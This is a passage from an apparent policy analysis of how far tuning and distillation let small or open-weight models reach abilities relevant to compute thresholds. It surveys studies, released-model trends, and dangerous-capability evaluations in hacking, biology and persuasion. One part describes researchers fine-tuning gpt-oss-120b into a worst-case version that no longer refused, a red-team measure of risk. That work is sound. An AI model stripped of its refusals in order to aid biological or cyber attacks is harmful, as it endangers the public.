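So a developer choosing between base models that already exist should often take the larger one and train it on short answers. For total training compute, which is what the thresholds measure, adding reasoning to a small model is the better bargain, though the saving is modest outside open-ended work. (Both sets of students learned from the same teacher, so these gains are for the reasoning alone and not for distillation as a whole.)

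### Small students and strong teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training on long chains of reasoning could make small student models worse. They fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The solutions came from two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one writing long chains of reasoning and the other short ones. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

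| Student | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long reasoning became the better choice between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and between 3 and 8 billion for Llama students. The better teacher also depended on the student's size. A 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion one, while a 32-billion-parameter student did better with the larger teacher.

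Li and colleagues call this the *learnability gap*. It was smaller in students that already specialized in mathematics and larger in base models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. The words whose ranking changed most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but", so some students may have learned to imitate the style of reasoning without being able to do the reasoning. Training on a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

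The gap is probably not a fixed limit on small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter students from DeepSeek and *Scale or Reason?* both learned long reasoning well, but they had far more examples. When Boizard and colleagues used 300,000 mathematics examples, reasoning hurt open-ended mathematics at 0.5 billion parameters and helped at 1.5 billion. With the 1.3 million general examples, it helped even at 0.5 billion. The studies used different teachers and tests, so their results don't form a clean trend. Still, Boizard and colleagues' students needed fewer parameters to benefit, even though they started from base models, which should have made learning harder. This agrees with the capacity-gap finding that more training lets a student use a stronger teacher.

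### Adding abilities or drawing them out

Reinforcement learning can improve a small model without a teacher. For mathematics and code, a program usually checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only does the latter, the base model, and so the compute used to train it, limits what tuning can achieve.

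Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by allowing many attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of doing so in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt from 1 to 50 percent adds 49 points to the usual score, pass@1, but can add at most 8 points to pass@256.

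Tuned models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the tuned model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because among the hardest school problems that the base model got right, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model however many attempts they had. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not.

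*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replies that a model can gain new abilities even when the total falls. During training, the model usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If exactly one succeeds, the problem's estimated p is 12.5 percent, so its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can put other problems out of reach. On two harder tests, continuing training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

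Tracking individual problems showed that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved no longer were. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A related method from the same study raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30.

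This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing, but a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model with a 0.2 percent chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also tested only models of around 7 billion parameters, and they attribute part of the gain from short training runs to models learning the expected answer format.

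The two views may differ less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until a model can combine them. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 400 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, it will succeed 59 percent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, so whether the ability counts as new depends on whether it is judged by single steps or by whole solutions. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) accepts evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

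Studies of models' internal workings haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning were near zero early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's final choice of words but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Since the two papers examined different features, both results could be true.

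Other evidence suggests that the starting model strongly influences what reinforcement learning will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eight training runs by different groups from one small model and ten from another. Independent runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems. Results from existing runs predicted those improvements better than measures available before training, including how often the starting model already solved each problem. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that new behaviour may appear near the limit of what the base model can do. A developer who tries to save compute by using a weaker base model can therefore still extend its abilities with reinforcement learning, but from a lower starting point.

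### When the domain changes

How well preference tuning works also depends on how closely its data resembles the eventual task. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tuned two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in one domain and tested them in another. A judge model compared their output with human-written answers.

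Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on Reddit summaries raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on Reddit posts from 45 to 85 percent. The same tuning raised its win rate on news articles from 16 to 38 percent, a little over half the gain in percentage points. A smaller change of subject mattered much less. A model tuned on engineering questions had a win rate of 64 percent on those and 62 percent on cooking questions.

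Fine-tuning on summaries written by a larger model was the best remedy for news articles, raising the win rate there to 83 percent without any preference tuning. But this again depends on a larger model as a teacher, and Karouzos and colleagues found that this kind of training made the models' outputs much less varied.

Reasoning distillation has a similar problem, which is worst in small students. When Boizard and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, using reasoning examples instead of short answers lowered scores on open-ended general tasks by 23.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 1.6 points at 14 billion.

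### Where substitution is large and where it stops

Tuning replaces the most compute when the base model already has an ability that pretraining brings out slowly. The clearest example is following instructions, where a gain equivalent to using thousands of times more compute is weak evidence of what a model can do. For mathematics, science and code, many of the better-supported estimates are equivalent to using about 4 to 30 times the compute, and some of the higher ones require many attempts per question. Gains on broad multiple-choice questions are smaller, and several techniques had no measurable effect outside the tasks they were designed for.

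How far tuning and distillation can substitute for compute depends partly on the student model's size and its base model. Students with 7 billion parameters or more learned from strong reasoners even with few examples, while smaller students needed more examples, simpler examples or a base model already strong in the subject. A developer who relies on imitation is also limited by the best available teacher, and one trying to train the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to copy.

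Large models can also gain more from these techniques than small ones. In *Scale or Reason?*, learning to reason widened the 14-billion-parameter student's lead over the 3-billion-parameter student from 13.7 to 19.3 points on open-ended mathematics.

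## Released models over time: how quickly small models catch up

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one technique, but developers combine many techniques with better data and longer pretraining. Released models show the combined effect. How fast small models have caught up depends a good deal on whether we measure in parameters, months or training compute.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of how much ability a model has for its size. They call it *capability density*:

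density = N₂ / N₁

A model's density is its effective size (N₂) divided by its actual number of parameters (N₁). Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Finding the effective size takes two fitted curves. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and used them to fit the first curve, which predicts loss on the test answers from parameter count and training tokens. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so the researchers used larger existing models to fit the second curve, which predicts test score from loss. Inverting both curves converts a model's score into its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get that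 score.

The earlier version of the study covered 29 open base models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, released by Meta in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models had reached about 3, and the highest density available had doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year.

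Density, like parameter count, does not account for how much text a model was trained on. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and cleaner data. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than the 5.5 × 10²³ for the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1. Developers in general now train on more text per parameter, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that this ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

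The density measure has weaknesses. A density of 3 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 means it performs like a reference model with 27 billion parameters. The largest reference model had 0.8 billion, so this estimate extends the reference curve more than thirtyfold. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train too closely to the tests, which inflates density.

The most serious objection concerns what the tests cover. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a model can learn a more compact way to solve equations but can't work out the year a museum was founded, so it has to use parameters to store it. Li put 1,311 factual questions, many of them obscure, to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Ten times the parameters raised accuracy by about 15 points. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have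 gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li repeated the calculation for four standard tests, using scores that developers had published.

| Test | Models | Gain per year at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 30 | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 10 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 7 points |
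| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.4 points |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster small models have improved on it. Phi-4 showed the same split between contest mathematics and obscure facts. Small models may have improved more on facts than Li's results show, because Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer and some newer models refuse more often. Li's result is also about parameters, so it doesn't show whether developers can now teach a model of a given size the same facts with less compute. A small model with a search engine can also look up much of what it hasn't stored.

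### Months behind the frontier

Another way to measure catching up is by how long a model that runs on ordinary hardware takes to match the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, can hold a model with up to about 40 billion parameters if each takes roughly four bits. It then fitted one trend line to the best open models small enough for such a card and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the lines.

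| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mixture of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Arena rating | 12.4 months |

This is still the newest consumer-card estimate that Epoch AI lists. Small models lag most with the arena's human voters, which is where we'd expect them to lag least if preference tuning were the main reason they catch up. But ratings at the frontier were rising by only 80 points a year, so a lag of 12.4 months is about 83 points, which gives the frontier model a 62 percent chance of winning a vote against the small one.

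The real lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. The calculation also allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs more of the card's memory to hold them, which by the same calculation leaves room for about 25 billion parameters.

Qwen3-32B, which fits on one GPU, took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, two-thirds of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 20 times as many parameters, took only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

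The lag of open-weight models behind the leading models is a separate question from how quickly small models catch up, because many open-weight models are large. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest in spring 2026, has about a trillion parameters. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI had previously estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

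The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Estimates of the gap in hacking skill are similar, at six to seven months from Epoch AI in October 2026 and four to seven months from a British government institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

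All of these estimated lags may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

### Training compute for a fixed ability

The most useful figure for a compute threshold is the rate at which the FLOP needed for a given ability fall. The table pairs Epoch AI's index scores with its estimates of training compute, as of May 2026. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

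| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 119.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
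| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | Not published | 146.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Not published | 159.4 |

GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, is below the threshold but scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute. Gemma 2 9B came within 7 points of GPT-4 with one forty-ninth of the compute, though that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger Gemma model from which Google distilled it.

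Comparing a single pair of models can give a misleading rate of progress. The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than 4,000-fold in a year, which isn't believable. DeepSeek had released the first version of R1 a month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so much of the eightfold difference probably already existed between the two developers. Any pair will exaggerate progress if its earlier model used an unusual amount of compute for its score.

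Trends fitted to many models are more reliable than comparisons of individual models. Epoch AI estimates from its index that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Older estimates measured progress by loss on text and left out tuning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of 2.1 a year for 2012 to 2023 and compares it with 2.8 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months.

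Suppose an ability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the amount needed falls by a factor g each year. After t years it takes 10²⁶/gᵗ, which reaches 10²⁵ when

t = ln 10 / ln g

| Source of the rate | g | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| A round figure | 3 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | 6 | 1.3 |

So an ability that only models above California's threshold have today could appear in a model below the EU's threshold in one to three years, and in a model below 10²⁴ FLOP after another one to three. This assumes that the compute needed falls at the same rate for every ability, but Li's results suggest that it falls much faster for reasoning than for knowledge of obscure facts.

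Prices have fallen too, but they don't measure training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes this to competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. A developer can also lower the price of each answer by spending more on training, since a small model trained on far more text costs little to run. GPT-5.4 nano costs less to use than the full GPT-5.4 and scored about as well as the best models of a year earlier, but OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train nano or any model nano learned from.

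### Gains that appear at large scale

A single rate of progress may be misleading for another reason. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the innovations responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without each of several well-known improvements. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for other changes, such as better data, the total was still less than 100.

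Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scale. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

This happens when the two scaling laws have different exponents. If a transformer's loss (above the minimum possible) falls as C⁻ᵃ and an LSTM's as C⁻ᵇ, with a larger than b, then setting the losses equal gives

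gain ∝ C^(a/b − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute. If a were 1.25 times b, the gain would grow by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, for every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is on the trend for notable models in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training text accounts for a factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. A developer with a small compute budget has therefore gained much less from a decade of research than the headline figure implies.

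The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged the effect of changes in the exponents negligible. It based that judgement on historical models, in which newer methods usually came with bigger budgets, so their effects were hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for a bias towards large scale conclusive. That seems too strong for the size of the effect, but the growth from 8 to 29 was measured directly.

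The crossing-time table depends on the baseline used to measure efficiency gains. If developers kept training the same kind of transformer with more and more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would rise every year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A regulator needs to know how fast the compute needed for today's abilities will fall, starting from today's methods, and a rate measured from a 2012 baseline doesn't show that. Epoch AI's sixfold rate comes closer to measuring this because it is based on test scores of recent models.

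### Wider access and a rising frontier

Small models catch up to a fixed level of performance while the frontier keeps advancing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment to reach, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys better performance, including for the developers who invest most.

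The two effects are easy to see in a simple model like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index:

score = k log₁₀ F + b

Here F is training compute. If k is 10, a developer using 10²⁴ FLOP scores 20 points below one using 10²⁶. A sixfold gain in efficiency raises b by 10 × log₁₀ 6, or about 8 points, for both of them. The smaller developer can now reach a score that used to take six times as much compute, but it is still 20 points behind. New methods that raise k instead help the larger developer more. If k rises to 11, the gap grows to 22 points.

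The June 2026 figures in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) are consistent with this. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, Claude Fable 5 was at 60.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these abilities will then spread. Governments and companies can prepare defences in between. Large developers may also widen their lead by raising their budgets faster than others or keeping their methods secret. They lose that lead on tasks with a performance ceiling. Once a small model reads handwritten digits correctly more than 99 percent of the time, for example, a larger one can do little better. A harmful task could also have a ceiling, and the leader's extra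 ability would then give no protection against small models that reach it.

Their measure of efficiency is performance per dollar, so it rises when chips get cheaper. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't reduce the FLOP an ability requires. Only better methods and data can bring that requirement below a legal threshold. When a developer releases a model's parameters, everyone can use its abilities immediately, without training anything.

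### Causes that can't be separated

None of these trends shows how much of the catching up is due to preference tuning or distillation. For the densing law, Xiao and colleagues measured only base models, so density rose quickly even without a separate tuning stage. But they note that many developers now mix fine-tuning examples into pretraining, so the base models may already have had some tuning.

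They compared several smaller models with the larger ones that developers had distilled, or stripped of less useful parameters, to make them. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its source. They suggest that the others may not have been trained for long enough.

Epoch AI's sixfold annual gain is about three times the 2.1-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found without tuning, but that ratio doesn't measure the effect of tuning and reasoning. Epoch AI's figure comes from test scores of recent models, and the other comes from loss on text between 2012 and 2023. Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to inference, which neither figure includes.

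Better data is just as hard to isolate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web collections differed in training efficiency by at most a factor of three, while the makers of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Stronger models wrote some of the best recent data, as with phi-4, so the same improvement can count as better data or as distillation. The difference matters for the lag because only a developer who doesn't depend on a stronger model could reach a new ability first on a small budget.

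## Tests of dangerous capabilities in small models

Lawmakers set compute thresholds because of a few severe harms, such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking. A small model that matches larger ones on contest mathematics may still lack the abilities those harms require, so researchers test for those abilities separately.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, which aren't necessarily small. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Governments test open-weight models because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. The results are better evidence of how fast dangerous abilities spread than of how little compute can produce them.

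### What the tests measure

Biology and chemistry tests mostly consist of questions written by experts. In some, the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The questions test practical knowledge that a novice would lack, and few of them mention weapons.

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles in which the model must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. In harder ones, it must turn a known flaw into a working attack. The hardest are *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model must complete a long chain of steps by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Ranges are also the main evidence on how well models work alone on long tasks, though "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

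To test persuasion, researchers show people messages written by a model and measure whether their opinions change.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 117 billion parameters, of which it uses about 5 billion for each token. OpenAI says training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which implies roughly 1.5 to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold.

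For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the model before its release and tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler use, one million dollars buys about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Microsoft used to train phi-4. The assumed budget therefore allowed for far more tuning compute than InstructGPT used.

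The researchers trained one version for biology and another for hacking, and compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. o3 had not received the same specialised training, and would probably have had a larger lead if it had.

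Tuning hardly changed the hacking scores. The tuned model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. Without hints, every model scored zero on the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues also tried text distillation, using successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and that didn't help either. They attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

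More attempts could have made up some of the difference. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles at least once. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

As with preference tuning, training helped most where the model already had the knowledge and least where the task required a long series of good decisions. But the hacking version had only 264 puzzles to learn from, and Wallace and colleagues say further pretraining on biology might have added more than their method did. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release.

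OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach High capability in either field even after this training. That conclusion covers only one model, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly test open-weight models and publish the results. In 2025 CAISI found that the best US model it tested solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, a wider gap than in other fields.

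The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The table compares its scores, in percent, with the best of three US models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best US model |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
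| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |

The small gaps in the first two rows don't establish that GLM-5.2 has almost caught up. Scores on those tests are near the maximum, so they couldn't show a large gap if there was one. The gap is widest on tasks that take many steps. PortBench is also private, so developers can't have trained on its questions.

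The tests a developer chooses to report can hide the difference. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 model appeared roughly level with leading US models, but CAISI found that it trailed on several tests DeepSeek hadn't reported. Overall, CAISI put V4 eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured a lag of four to seven months between open and closed models in hacking, down from six to ten for most open models released in 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on "The Last Ones". The seven-month figure rests on fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long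 task.

The open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two.

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did better, but it still couldn't do the hardest tasks. The table gives results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

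| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the gap. This explanation would fit the narrow skills of DeepSeek's distilled models, but the two institutes didn't test it.

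By the end of the year, an open-weight model had reached the June frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became available in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI concludes that the gap to the frontier has broadly held while freely available models have become more capable. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two others had done so by 1 December.

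None of these lags applies to biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than US models did, but CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

### Specialised biology models

Some biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a protein folds or propose new sequences, and they need far less compute than the largest language models.

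EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Arc Institute trained the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the 6ND formula, that comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have no separate threshold for models trained on biological data.

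A threshold of 10²³ operations would have been too low to be useful for general models, since GPT-3 had already passed it in 2020. For biology models, it excluded the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 but included ESM3 and Evo 2. The thousandfold difference between the general and biology thresholds reflects the data the models learn from, not preference tuning or distillation.

Even within biology, training compute doesn't reflect differences in training data. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Adding those genomes would have changed the FLOP count very little. Turning a designed sequence into a pathogen also takes a laboratory and people who know how to work in one. General models could help people with the laboratory work, which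 is why the tests include so many questions about laboratory mistakes.

### Harms that need little ability

Many harmful uses of AI don't require a leading model. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to these uses. Puri, a researcher at RAND, a US policy institute, calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. The label refers to the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

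Puri first collected scores for over 5,000 open models on six tests and averaged each model's scores. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given average score by then and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year, close to the rate in the densing law. The best model on the list scored 52 percent, so the trend describes middling ability. Puri acknowledges that developers may have trained some models to do well on these tests.

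The second part of the study estimates the computation needed to repeat real campaigns of disinformation, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and phishing. Puri broke each campaign down into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured how much computation each piece required on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. Ten of these chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns.

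The disinformation campaign, modelled on one around the Brexit referendum with 50,000 to 100,000 posts, takes little compute. If each of 100,000 posts is 100 tokens long, a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 30 billion × 10 million, or 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, to write them. An A100 chip could do that in about half an hour at its full rated speed, or in about a day at 2 percent of that speed.

Ordinary business and academic uses took more compute than any of these campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

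The simulation shows that an attacker could afford to produce the material, but not that the material would work. Puri says that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough.

The best evidence that small models have dangerous capabilities concerns persuasion. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that were about as persuasive as those of many larger models. This may be because one short message can only change people's minds so much, which would leave a better model little room to improve. Puri's evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5. Puri extends it to small models on the grounds that several now rank above Claude 3.5 on the chatbot arena, but ratings based on preference are a poor guide to other abilities, as Gemma's results with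 SimPO showed.

### Real attacks with cheap models

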